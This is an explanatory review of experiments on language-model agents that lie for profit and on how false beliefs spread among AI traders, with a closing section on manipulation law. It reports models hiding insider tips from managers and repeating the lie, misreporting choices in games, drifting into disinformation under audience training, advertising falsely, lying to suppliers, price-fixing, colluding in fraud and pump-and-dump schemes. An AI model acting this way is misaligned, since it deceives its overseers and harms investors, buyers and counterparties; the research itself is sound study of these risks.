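The reinforcement-learning traders in simulated markets could mislead others without understanding what their orders or posts meant, whereas a language model can write in its notes that a claim is false and then make the claim anyway. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in models that trade, play simple games, write advertisements and run shops. The interpretation of a lie in these experiments depends on what led to it. The researchers may have told the model to lie, suggested lying through a role or a hint, or trained the model on rewards that favour falsehood. If they did none of these, the lie was unprompted.

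### The insider-trading test

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an AI investment manager at a fictional firm. According to Shkolnikov, GPT-4 was under pressure to perform, received an insider tip, traded on it, and then reported the trade to its manager without disclosing the tip. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* reports that it kept hiding the tip even when asked about it. No prompt told it to lie, but its role and the pressure gave it a motive. How often it made the trade depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from permissive or profit-centred to strongly discouraging.

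GPT-4 deceived its manager rather than the public. The merger in the tip was real within the scenario, so buying on it would push the share price towards its fundamental value. In the profit formula, the lie reduces q, the chance of getting caught, but does not change public belief, b. The experiment tests whether a model will lie to protect a profit it has already made. A model might be willing to do that but not to lie to investors to create a profit, or the reverse.

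In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models were versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 with up to 70 billion parameters, well behind today's best models. Each model saw a private tip about a merger and a public recommendation to hold the stock. The researchers combined four sets of instructions (ethical, neutral, profit-maximising and ruthless) with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a high risk of getting caught, and ran each combination 100 times per model. They also tested teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third decided and reported to the manager.

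| | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 68% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it traded | 91% | 91% |
| Repeated the lie when questioned, if it had hidden the tip | 97% | almost 100% |
| Did all three, out of all runs | 31% | 62% |

The results varied mostly in whether the model traded on the tip. After trading, models nearly always hid that they had used the tip and stuck to their story. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, wrote in its private reasoning that it needed a deceptive answer, then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted strong potential in the company. These results cover only runs in which the model had already broken a rule, so they don't show that a typical model would lie about a trade nine times in ten.

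Teams behaved worst when the firm's survival was at stake. Even with ethical instructions, they traded on the tip, hid it and repeated the lie in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents. Onyame and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination, and they found team members sharing cover stories. However, although nobody instructed the teams to deceive, the information agent's role included passing on private as well as public market signals, which may have made using the tip look like part of the job.

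Training the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, cut the single agents' overall rate of lying from 31% to 16%, and a further round of training cut it to 6%.

### Whether the lie could work

Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to find out why a model conceals the tip. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may give a false answer even when it assigns a higher probability to the true one. In a simpler test about an equipment log, roughly one in five sampled answers was false when the sampling settings allowed a false answer at all. He therefore measured how strongly each model favoured "No" over "Yes" before it answered whether it had received inside information.

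He then varied whether the manager, Amy, had already seen the tip herself, in which case denying it could not fool her. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy had not seen the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These differences depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma the difference was 59 points when the question was framed positively and 8 when it was framed negatively, and for Qwen it was 25 and 1.

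The evidence that they lied for money is weaker. Telling Gemma to maximise quarterly returns raised its preference for concealment by 12 points when hiding the tip protected the profit, and still raised it by 3 points when hiding the tip meant losing the profit. For Qwen the figures were 9 and 4. A model working out how to make the most money should have become less inclined to hide the tip in the second case. The models seem partly to have been playing the role of a profit-driven trader. They may also have misunderstood the stakes, since Shkolnikov's checks suggested that they had not reliably taken in who would gain what.

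In a last comparison, some models received a goal (keep the profit) and a reason to hide the tip (the compliance department would reverse the trade). Others also received the tactic, which was to tell Amy that the trade came from public analysis. Adding the tactic raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

### Games in which lying pays

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, by Samuel Taylor and Benjamin Bergen, tested 18 models in games that never mentioned deception. The model secretly chooses A or B and sends the other player a message before that player chooses. In the competitive game, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If a model that wins on a match chooses A but writes that it chose B, an opponent who believes the message will pick A and lose.

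A model that wrote messages at random would also misreport its choice about half the time. Taylor and Bergen therefore repeated the game with small changes that removed the reason to lie. In one version, every payoff was zero. In another, the opponent had already chosen, so the message could not influence that choice. Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice more often in the competitive game than in the zero-payoff version, and eleven did so more often when the opponent had yet to choose.

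After correcting for the number of comparisons, Taylor and Bergen count only four models as sensitive to the payoffs. These models lied significantly more in the competitive game than in a cooperative one, in which both players do best by choosing the same option. The contrast may be weak because models that misreported in the cooperative game usually promised to cooperate and then took the safe option, which also protects their own score.

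Models that did better on two reasoning tests also tended to adjust their lying more in response to the incentive, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.59 in four of six comparisons. Qwen and Mistral models with extra reasoning training misreported more than the ordinary versions, but their training differs in many ways, so something other than reasoning could be the cause. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misreporting in eight models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misreporting altogether, while Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often.

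The models lied without being prompted to, and the changes to the game make this the best evidence that some models lie selectively when it helps them. But they were playing for points in a game where a human opponent would expect bluffing. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Training a model to win over an audience

A model can also learn to write falsehoods from an audience that likes them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. In every prompt, they instructed the model to stay faithful to its source, which was a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article.

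The audience was 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini. They compared two texts and chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to write more texts like the ones most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trains it to predict the reasons audience members gave. The audience saw only the finished texts and had no source to check them against, so it could not penalise invented details.

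Once the models were trained, GPT-4o judged texts based on 1,024 new sources for each task. It counted a pitch as misrepresentation if the pitch involved conduct that would probably be unfair or deceptive under US consumer law. It counted a post as disinformation if the post contained a number that was not in the source article. For instance, one trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. This measure of disinformation misses false statements that contain no numbers.

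El and Zou found that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and that a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The rises in sales and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so a model with a 6.3% rise won 56.3% of its contests against its untrained version. The increases in deceptive marketing and disinformation are relative changes, which the table shows alongside the base rates.

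| Task, model and training | Extra wins (points) | Texts with falsehoods, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% to 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% to 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91% to 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Sales, Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91% to 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Posts, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.4 | 1.66% to 3.97% | +139.2% |
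| Posts, Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% to 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Posts, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.8 | 7.78% to 6.64% | −14.7% |
| Posts, Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% to 5.53% | −28.9% |

The headline figures for sales come from two different training methods. With text feedback, which produced the 14.0% figure, misleading pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. That increase is smaller than the variation in the judge's own counts. When it assessed the untrained model's pitches three times, it flagged 18 once and 26 twice. The increase in Qwen's posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, is much better supported, because the judge gave nearly the same count each time. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate with training and also won more likes.

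The falsehoods can explain only a small part of the models' success. After text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing an invented figure rose by about 3 percentage points. If all of those additional posts had won, instead of half of them, that would account for about 1.6 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained. The same calculation for Llama's pitches gives less than 0.2 of 5.9 points. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by half, but its sales hardly changed. The models must have won mostly through better writing, and much of the false material looks like a by-product of a more vivid style.

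El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. They also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across all their measures, harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons for the first audience, but in only 13 of 20 for the second. Misleading sales pitches increased in every case for both audiences, though often only slightly.

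These models deceived despite instructions not to. Training on the audience's choices introduced the falsehoods, and a firm that tuned a model on clicks or sales would be doing much the same. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini for the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built an online marketplace called TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o plays all the buyers and sellers. A seller decides whether to make a good or a poor product and how to advertise it. The platform sets the prices, and buyers discover the quality only after paying. A seller earns $4 on a good product, $1 on a poor one sold honestly, and $6 on a poor one advertised as good. A buyer deceived by the false advertisement loses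 $4.

In the basic market, sellers risk only their public ratings. In the other version, they can attach a warrant, an $8 deposit that they forfeit if a buyer proves the advertisement false. A successful challenge turns the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss. By these numbers, making a good product pays better than making a false claim with a warrant if buyers challenge more than a quarter of such claims. Buyers have reason to challenge, because it costs $1 and wins the $8, leaving a cheated buyer $3 ahead after the loss on the purchase.

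With ratings alone, an average of 46 out of 357 sales were false (about 13%), compared with 14 out of 462 (3%) when warrants were available. Sellers as a group earned about a third more with warrants because buyers bought more. The researchers ran each market only five times and the number of false sales varied a lot, but the drop is in the direction we would expect from the incentive.

The 13% is lower than the sellers' stated intentions would suggest. Before the sellers acted, Lei and colleagues asked them about five weaknesses of rating systems, and 100% said they intended to cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter. This is the paper's most striking figure, but it measures stated intentions rather than actual cheating, and the questions may have given the sellers the idea.

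False sales in the ratings-only market fell from an average of 46 to between 7 and 10 when the researchers added messages about rising fees, a price war or debt. Sellers in the runs with these messages could also talk to one another, so it is hard to tell how much the financial pressure and the conversation each contributed to the drop. Warrants nearly eliminated false sales under rising fees and debt, but made little difference in a price war.

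The 13% rate is not evidence that AI sellers are unusually dishonest, because human sellers can do worse. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reproduces results from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which people overcharged 62% to 79% of the time in the versions that allowed overcharging. Those sellers offered expert services, as a car mechanic does, so the rates are not directly comparable.

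GPT-4o advertised falsely without being instructed to, but the rules listed advertised quality and true quality as separate choices, which made the option of lying apparent to sellers.

### Running a vending machine for a year

Models have more freedom to invent their own tactics in the business simulations of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the main simulation, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run rival machines.

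Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it was also buying from competitors. The lie won a 40% price cut, according to Claude World, an unofficial website. The model also invented quotes from rival suppliers, and its end-of-year review listed avoiding refunds as a successful strategy. Like a false market rumour, the lie to the supplier created a false belief that changed a price and led to profit, but the model had to convince only one listener.

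Misconduct fell and then rose again in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved much like Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.8 stopped all of this misconduct except price-fixing and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that false quotes returned with Fable 5, which told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

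The models differ in skill as well as honesty, so differences in their profits don't establish that honesty lowers profit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, the more deceptive model lost.

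Opus 5 was told to make more money than the other models in the Arena. Nobody told it to lie, but the setting may have suggested it. Futurism reports that the simulated suppliers are sometimes dishonest, and that GPT-5.1 did badly largely because it trusted them too much. Individual examples can't show how often a model lies, or whether it lied for profit or carelessly made something up. Distinguishing those two explanations would require a matched run in which the model did not benefit from a lower price.

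### A claim about trading agents

None of these sellers was trying to move the price of a financial asset. But in *SoK*, a survey of security risks for AI agents that handle money, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that recent evidence suggests trading agents can drift into behaviour resembling manipulation even when their only stated goal is profit.

The survey's only cited evidence is Byrd's experiment, which is weak evidence that his trader learned to mislead anyone, so the survey adds no independent support. In a stronger test, a single language model would own shares, write to investors and be told that it could sell afterwards. None of the experiments above combines these conditions.

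### Invited lies, suspected tests and simulated customers

A scenario with a profitable secret, a firm in danger and a manager who asks an awkward question can test whether a model is able to lie under pressure, but it is poorly suited to estimating how often a model will lie at work, where illegal tips are rare. Shkolnikov goes further and argues that GPT-4 was continuing a story whose role and goal the researchers had supplied. His results partly support this argument, because naming the tactic had a large effect.

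But real users also give agents roles and goals. An owner who tells an agent to beat its rivals gives it roughly the same instruction as the Arena did, and dishonest suppliers exist outside simulations. Taylor and Bergen's results are also harder to dismiss as storytelling. The researchers kept the scenario and changed only the payoffs or the order of play, and many of the models lied less when they had nothing to gain.

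Language models may also suspect that they are being tested, because they read the whole scenario and may notice that the firm is fictional or the timing too neat. Goldstein's view that AI agents can't tell an experiment from reality is plausible for a trading agent that sees only prices, but less so for a language model. It is unclear which way this suspicion would bias the results. A model that thinks its honesty is being assessed might behave better than it would in real use, while one that takes the scenario for a game might lie more freely, as people do in poker.

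In one comparison, Shkolnikov told the models that the trader and its portfolio were fictional and that their own performance would be scored separately. The score shifted their preference for concealment by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 points for the fictional trader's profit. The two rewards differed in size, so the comparison is only exploratory, but it suggests that a model that recognizes a scenario as fictional may respond to whatever it thinks will score well.

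The simulated customers in El and Zou's study included fictional characters, among them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. To test whether the results held for real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. But the participants could not check the product descriptions either, and El and Zou note that real users may know enough to penalize invented claims.

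An earlier experiment with human buyers gives some support to the main result of TruthMarketTwin. Lei and colleagues cite this experiment, by Mehta and co-authors, in which AI sellers also advertised falsely when ratings were the only check on them, and did so less when warrants were available. El and Zou write that simulated customers will become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them.

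Share markets also have short sellers, who profit from exposing a lie much as buyers do when they collect on a warrant. The audience in El and Zou's study got no reward for exposing lies.

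## How false beliefs spread among many AI agents

A false report about a share earns money only if enough traders, with enough money, act on it to move the price. The profit formula represents this effect as p′(b), the amount the price moves when belief changes. AI traders now read financial news too, and many of them use the same sources. Suppose 1,500 retail agents, about 1% of those connected to Robinhood in September 2026, follow the same tiny company. If a false report persuades 40% of them to buy $1,000 worth of shares each, they spend $600,000, which could exceed the company's normal daily trading.

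In nearly all the experiments on how false beliefs spread among AI agents, the researchers wrote the falsehoods themselves or told certain agents to cause harm. The results are therefore evidence about what happens after somebody lies, not about whether rewarding an agent for profit would lead it to lie.

### How easily AI traders accept false news

*Fake News, Real Crashes* measures how often a fabricated news item changes a trading agent's decision. The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and traded 15 American stocks. In a study of about 10,000 decisions, false items changed this agent's decision 62% of the time on average. When the researchers repeated 150 of its decisions without adding anything, none changed, so random variation can't explain the result.

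Larger models resisted somewhat better. On five of the most effective items, GPT-4o changed its decision 44% of the time and GPT-5 45%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and they may do better. Real agents often have a search tool or another way to check a story, but the agents tested here had neither.

False news can change a trading agent's decisions without making the agent lose money or the liar profit. The researchers replayed two months of real prices and fed the agent false good news day after day. The agent ended up $1,309 better off on average than without the false news, mostly because one of the six stocks rose sharply. The replayed prices could not react to the agent's orders, so the study doesn't measure how far a false report would move a market.

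The effect also depends on what else a trader reads. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, added false social media posts to the material that AI trading systems read about Apple in November 2021. A random mixture of positive and negative posts did little harm. Uniformly negative posts, which imitated a short-and-distort campaign, made the forecasts more pessimistic and cut returns. When 15% of the posts were false, a single agent that read everything earned 5.2 percentage points less over the month, while a system with separate analysts for social media, news and company accounts earned 0.6 points less. When three quarters of the posts were false, the shortfalls were 5.4 and 4.4 points, so the separate analysts helped much less. The test covers one stock, one month and one small model.

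### Why shared errors do not cancel out

If traders make independent mistakes, some overvalue a share while others undervalue it, and much of the error disappears from the average. If they have all read the same false report, it doesn't. For N traders whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding traders reduces the error from their independent mistakes but not the error from mistakes they share. Suppose each trader's estimate is typically wrong by $2. With 100 traders whose errors are uncorrelated, the average estimate is typically wrong by 20 cents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by $1.42, and even a million traders would only bring that down to $1.41.

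*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* estimates this correlation from the answers of seven models to 64 trading scenarios. About half of a single model's variance would remain no matter how many models were added. More capable models also behaved more alike, whether or not the same company had made them, so buying models from several developers may not give a market much variety. But seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs, so the link with capability is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The measure also counts every reaction except the response to the gap between price and value, so some of the similarity may be a sensible shared response to a price trend or an analyst's opinion.

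The paper also simulates a market in which an asset's value starts at 100, jumps to 120 and later falls to 90. Language-model traders see a noisy estimate of that value, while other traders buy and sell at random. With neutral commentary, the language models kept the price closer to the asset's value than the random traders did on their own, and every order the models placed pushed the price in the right direction.

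The researchers then made the commentary hostile, with all eight comments in every round claiming that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. When language models made up the whole market, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

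This was an unusually severe test, because no commentator disagreed and no trader had a separate source of information. In the 2013 AP hoax, by contrast, the White House denied the story within minutes. The test also partly measured obedience, because the agents were told which figure to use.

### Agents that read one another's messages

Evidence is mixed on whether language models follow the crowd. In their survey of trading agents, Ren and colleagues describe experiments at the Federal Reserve in which models relied mostly on their own information and herded less than people did. The survey also cites a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst's rating they saw, even a fake one.

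In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed 200 agents over seven trading days in October 2026. The agents ran on four recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and traded in practice accounts at live market prices. Some groups of ten worked in isolation, while others shared a message board or their notes. None of the agents had a harmful role.

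On 6 October, one agent found a news item that looked back at a March attack on American soldiers in Kuwait. It mistook this for a new attack and cited it in its notes as a reason to keep an energy investment. A second agent repeated the claim less than two and a half minutes later, and a third used it in its reasoning. A fourth agent checked the story and published a correction seven and a half minutes after the original note. The first agent received the correction the next day, yet every later version of its notes still described a new attack. One case isn't enough to estimate how often corrections fail.

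Agents copied each other's phrases more readily than each other's trades. Seeing a groupmate's new post made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase from it. Seeing the post had no detectable effect on that morning's trades, although the data are consistent with an effect of up to about 9 points. Over the whole period, however, agents that could communicate sold together more often. In their groups, 40% to 91% of sales came within half an hour of a groupmate's sale of the same stock, compared with 14% to 53% in the isolated groups.

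But isolated agents can also make the same trade. All 50 agents that ran on Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that could not communicate. A regulator who saw 50 identical purchases could easily mistake them for the result of a rumour or a conspiracy.

A false rumour can affect traders who never read it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how deceived agents sell, the price falls, and other agents sell because of the lower price, for instance to limit their losses. These other agents may believe nothing false about the company, so correcting the rumour would not remove their reason for selling.

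### How many harmful agents it takes

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many harmful agents it takes to disrupt a simulated society of traders. Between 100 and 2,000 agents exchange messages over a social network and trade in a shared market for thirty days. The ordinary agents receive private hints about value and messages from their contacts. Some look for cheap assets, some follow price trends, and some copy others. The harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme.

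A run counts as a collapse if the promotion spreads widely and the market is also in serious trouble on the same day. The researchers calculate a daily severity score:

S = min(q / 0.55, max(d / 0.21, L / 0.85))

q measures how widely the promotion has spread, d how far the price is out of line, and L how scarce trading partners have become. Collapse means that S reaches 1 on any day. For example, with q = 0.66, d = 0.105 and L = 0.85, S is exactly 1 because the promotion has spread far enough and trading has become difficult enough, even though the price is only halfway to its cutoff. The researchers chose these cutoffs for the simulation, and they don't correspond to any regulatory standard.

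The table shows the point at which collapse is as likely as not.

| Agents in the society | Harmful share | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

The required share falls as the society grows because the required number rises more slowly than the society's size. Zhang and colleagues fit the share to N^−0.222, where N is the size of the society, so the number, which is the share times N, follows N^0.778. Each time the society doubles, the share falls by about 14% and the number rises by about 71%.

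Further runs help to explain this. Below the point of collapse, doubling the number of harmful agents made the disruption about 3.2 times as severe. Doubling the size of the society while keeping the number of harmful agents fixed cut the severity by a little less than half. Doubling both therefore makes the disruption about 1.7 times as severe, so a larger society is closer to collapse at the same harmful share. These figures imply a steeper fall in the harmful share needed for collapse than the simulation produced, so they explain why the share falls but not by how much.

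The exponent is uncertain. For the two largest societies, the estimated share is the highest the researchers tried, so they did not observe what happens above it. Leaving out the largest society lowers the exponent from 0.222 to 0.176. In a smaller set of runs without that society, the results were compatible with no change in the share. The direction is still plausible because a standard model of contagion, in which people join in once enough of their contacts have, also gave a falling share and a rising number. The pattern may therefore have little to do with AI.

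How far messages travelled mattered much more than how strongly agents responded to them. Doubling the average number of contacts roughly halved the harmful share needed for collapse, lowering it by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents follow social information more closely changed it by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. When the researchers stopped harmful messages from travelling beyond their first recipients, the chance of collapse stayed below 50% at every harmful share they tested.

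By contrast, hiding the manipulation's effect on market conditions from the agents hardly changed the threshold. Counting only the spread of the promotion, not price or liquidity, gave the same thresholds. The shares in the table therefore mostly measure how easily a rumour spreads through this network, and are a poor guide to how many liars a real market could withstand.

At most 5 agents in the society of 100 and 10 in the society of 2,000 used a language model. Scripts controlled the rest. A fully scripted version gave a similar pattern, as did versions with five other language models, but each of those versions replaced the model in at most 5% of the agents. The prompt also set the goal for harmful agents that used a language model. It told them to act as pump-and-dump strategists and let them decide only how hard to promote the asset, in what tone, and when to sell.

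A single owner could run all 44 harmful accounts, so a society of 2,000 would not need 44 separate wrongdoers to reach the threshold.

### Fraud agents that work together

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used language models for every agent. They placed ten fraudsters among 100 ordinary users on a simulated social platform with public posts and private messages. They instructed the fraudsters to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money. The 28 kinds of scam ranged from false investments to fake charities, and none depended on moving a market price. The ordinary users ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model.

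| Model behind the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 was no more persuasive in private than Claude, but it defrauded more than twice as many users. It posted and commented far more than most other models, and its fraudsters supported one another's posts, so more users saw them. When the researchers removed the fraudsters' private channel for sharing information and planning, the share of users it defrauded fell from 41% to 17%. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but the other models almost never refused the task. These results show that the models would follow an instruction to defraud people, but not whether they would choose fraud for profit.

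Users running on better models were harder to fool. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 deceived 11% of the usual users, but only 1% when the users ran on it too. More capable AI traders might similarly reject some rumours that weaker ones believe, even if they tend to make the same mistakes when they are fooled.

Ten fraudsters defrauded 12 users out of 100, 15 out of 200 and 7 out of 500, so having more users to target did not give them many more victims. When the researchers increased both groups tenfold, the fraud took longer but reached a similar share of users, 16.5% compared with 18%. In WolfSociety, by contrast, a larger society was more vulnerable with the same share of harmful agents. But the two simulations measure different outcomes, and users in the fraud simulation could lose money one at a time without any wider collapse.

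Ren and colleagues also tested three defences against DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters, who defrauded 15% of users when no defence was in place. Warning labels on posts and private chats reduced this to 10%. This is weak evidence that labels help, because the same model defrauded between 11% and 15% of users in the paper's similar tests without labels. Fraudsters also succeeded slightly more often in private conversations with warnings than in those without.

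Banning accounts worked better. A separate language model read public activity and removed suspicious accounts, which cut the share of users defrauded to 3%. It caught about three quarters of the fraudsters and banned no ordinary users. In the third test, the researchers instructed users to warn others when they noticed or fell for a scam. When every user received this instruction, 2% lost money, and the result was nearly as good when only half received it.

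## Intent and legal responsibility when an AI agent misleads

Many laws against market manipulation depend on what the wrongdoer knew or wanted. An AI trader that learns by trial and error can mislead investors even if its designer wanted only a good return and never considered what it might post. People could then lose money without anyone having intended it.

Suppose an investment firm licenses a trading agent from a software developer. An employee connects it to the firm's brokerage account and a social media account, and instructs it only to maximise return. The agent buys 10,000 shares in a company at $10 each, falsely posts that the company has won a large government contract, and sells the shares at an average of $10.70. The firm has gained $7,000, and nobody there read the post before it went out.

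### Intent in American law

The SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits fraudulent schemes and "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling a security. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an investor who sues under the rule must prove "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud", which lawyers call scienter. In 1980 the Court extended this requirement to cases brought by the SEC. Carelessness is not enough, but the federal appeals courts accept recklessness, which usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care by someone who knew of the danger of misleading investors or could hardly have missed it.

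Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of transactions that creates "actual or apparent active trading" in a security or moves its price, if the trader acts "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". This purpose requirement distinguishes a manipulator from an investor whose large purchases happen to raise the price.

The post about the contract is false and would matter to investors, but finding anyone with the required state of mind is much harder. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the agent may have intended its readers to buy. But American law applies to persons, and no court appears to have treated a program's goal as a person's intent.

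When people use ordinary software to manipulate markets, prosecutors can look for the instructions those people gave. In 2015 a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of using a program for spoofing after its programmer testified that Coscia had wanted orders that would act like a decoy. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known. This approach works when a program follows fixed rules, but if a program learns its own tactics, a court may learn nothing about a particular post from the programmer's state of mind.

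Some American law does not require proof of intent. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act prohibits obtaining money through a false statement when selling a security, and the SEC need only prove negligence. The SEC could use this section against the firm in the example, which sold shares, but most courts don't let investors sue under it. An agent that merely leaves a rumour uncorrected is at less risk. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

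### "Ought to have known" in EU law

Article 12 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by its effects. Under Article 12(1)(c), spreading information that is likely to give "false or misleading signals" about a share counts as manipulation if the person responsible "knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading". A firm that connects an agent to social media, rewards it only for profit and does not check what it posts would struggle to argue that it could not have known. If the agent falsely claimed that a company had signed a contract, for example, the firm could have found the error by checking the company's announcements.

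For orders and trades, Article 12(1)(a) mentions no state of mind. It covers behaviour that gives or is likely to give misleading signals, unless the trader proves legitimate reasons and conformity with a market practice that the regulator has accepted. It could therefore cover the misleading orders placed by Cartea and colleagues' market-making algorithm, which benefited when those orders were filled. The American ban on spoofing in futures markets fits those orders badly because it requires an intent to cancel.

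| Rule | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 (US) | False statements and fraudulent schemes | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 9(a)(2) (US) | Trades that create activity or move the price | Purpose of getting others to trade |
| Section 17(a)(2) (US) | Obtaining money by a false statement in a sale | Negligence, in SEC cases |
| Article 12(1)(c) (EU) | Spreading false or misleading information | Knew or ought to have known |
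| Article 12(1)(a) (EU) | Orders, trades and other behaviour that send misleading signals | None stated |

Under Article 12, someone also commits manipulation by taking a position in a share, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. An agent could break this rule with a sincere and accurate opinion. EU regulators must be able to fine a company at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover for manipulation. The EU directive on criminal penalties, by contrast, only requires member states to punish intentional manipulation.

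Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that opaque, self-learning traders can undermine legal tests of both intent and causation. The European approach reduces the intent problem but not the causation problem, because a regulator would still have to show that the post was likely to move the price and then connect it to a person. Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, criticises American law for relying on intent, which she thinks makes it a weak deterrent to algorithmic manipulation.

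### The user, the firm, the developer and the broker

The employee who typed the instruction probably did not commit fraud under Rule 10b-5 if she had no warning of what the agent would do. But leaving the agent connected looks reckless if she had already seen it invent news in a test, or had read a note in which it wrote that the contract was unconfirmed but would lift the price. If she saw the false post and sold the shares herself, she could hardly deny intent. A private customer who connects an agent to her own account is in a similar position, but she has fewer ways to test it, so a court might expect less of her.

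The firm received the money and decided what the agent could do. An employer is normally liable for frauds its employees commit at work, but in this case no employee committed fraud. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, not as an agent in the legal sense. On that view, the firm arguably made the misleading statement itself, because it had authority over what was posted from its account. An American court would still need evidence that the firm was reckless, for example by ignoring test results. In the EU, the firm is the most obvious party to pursue.

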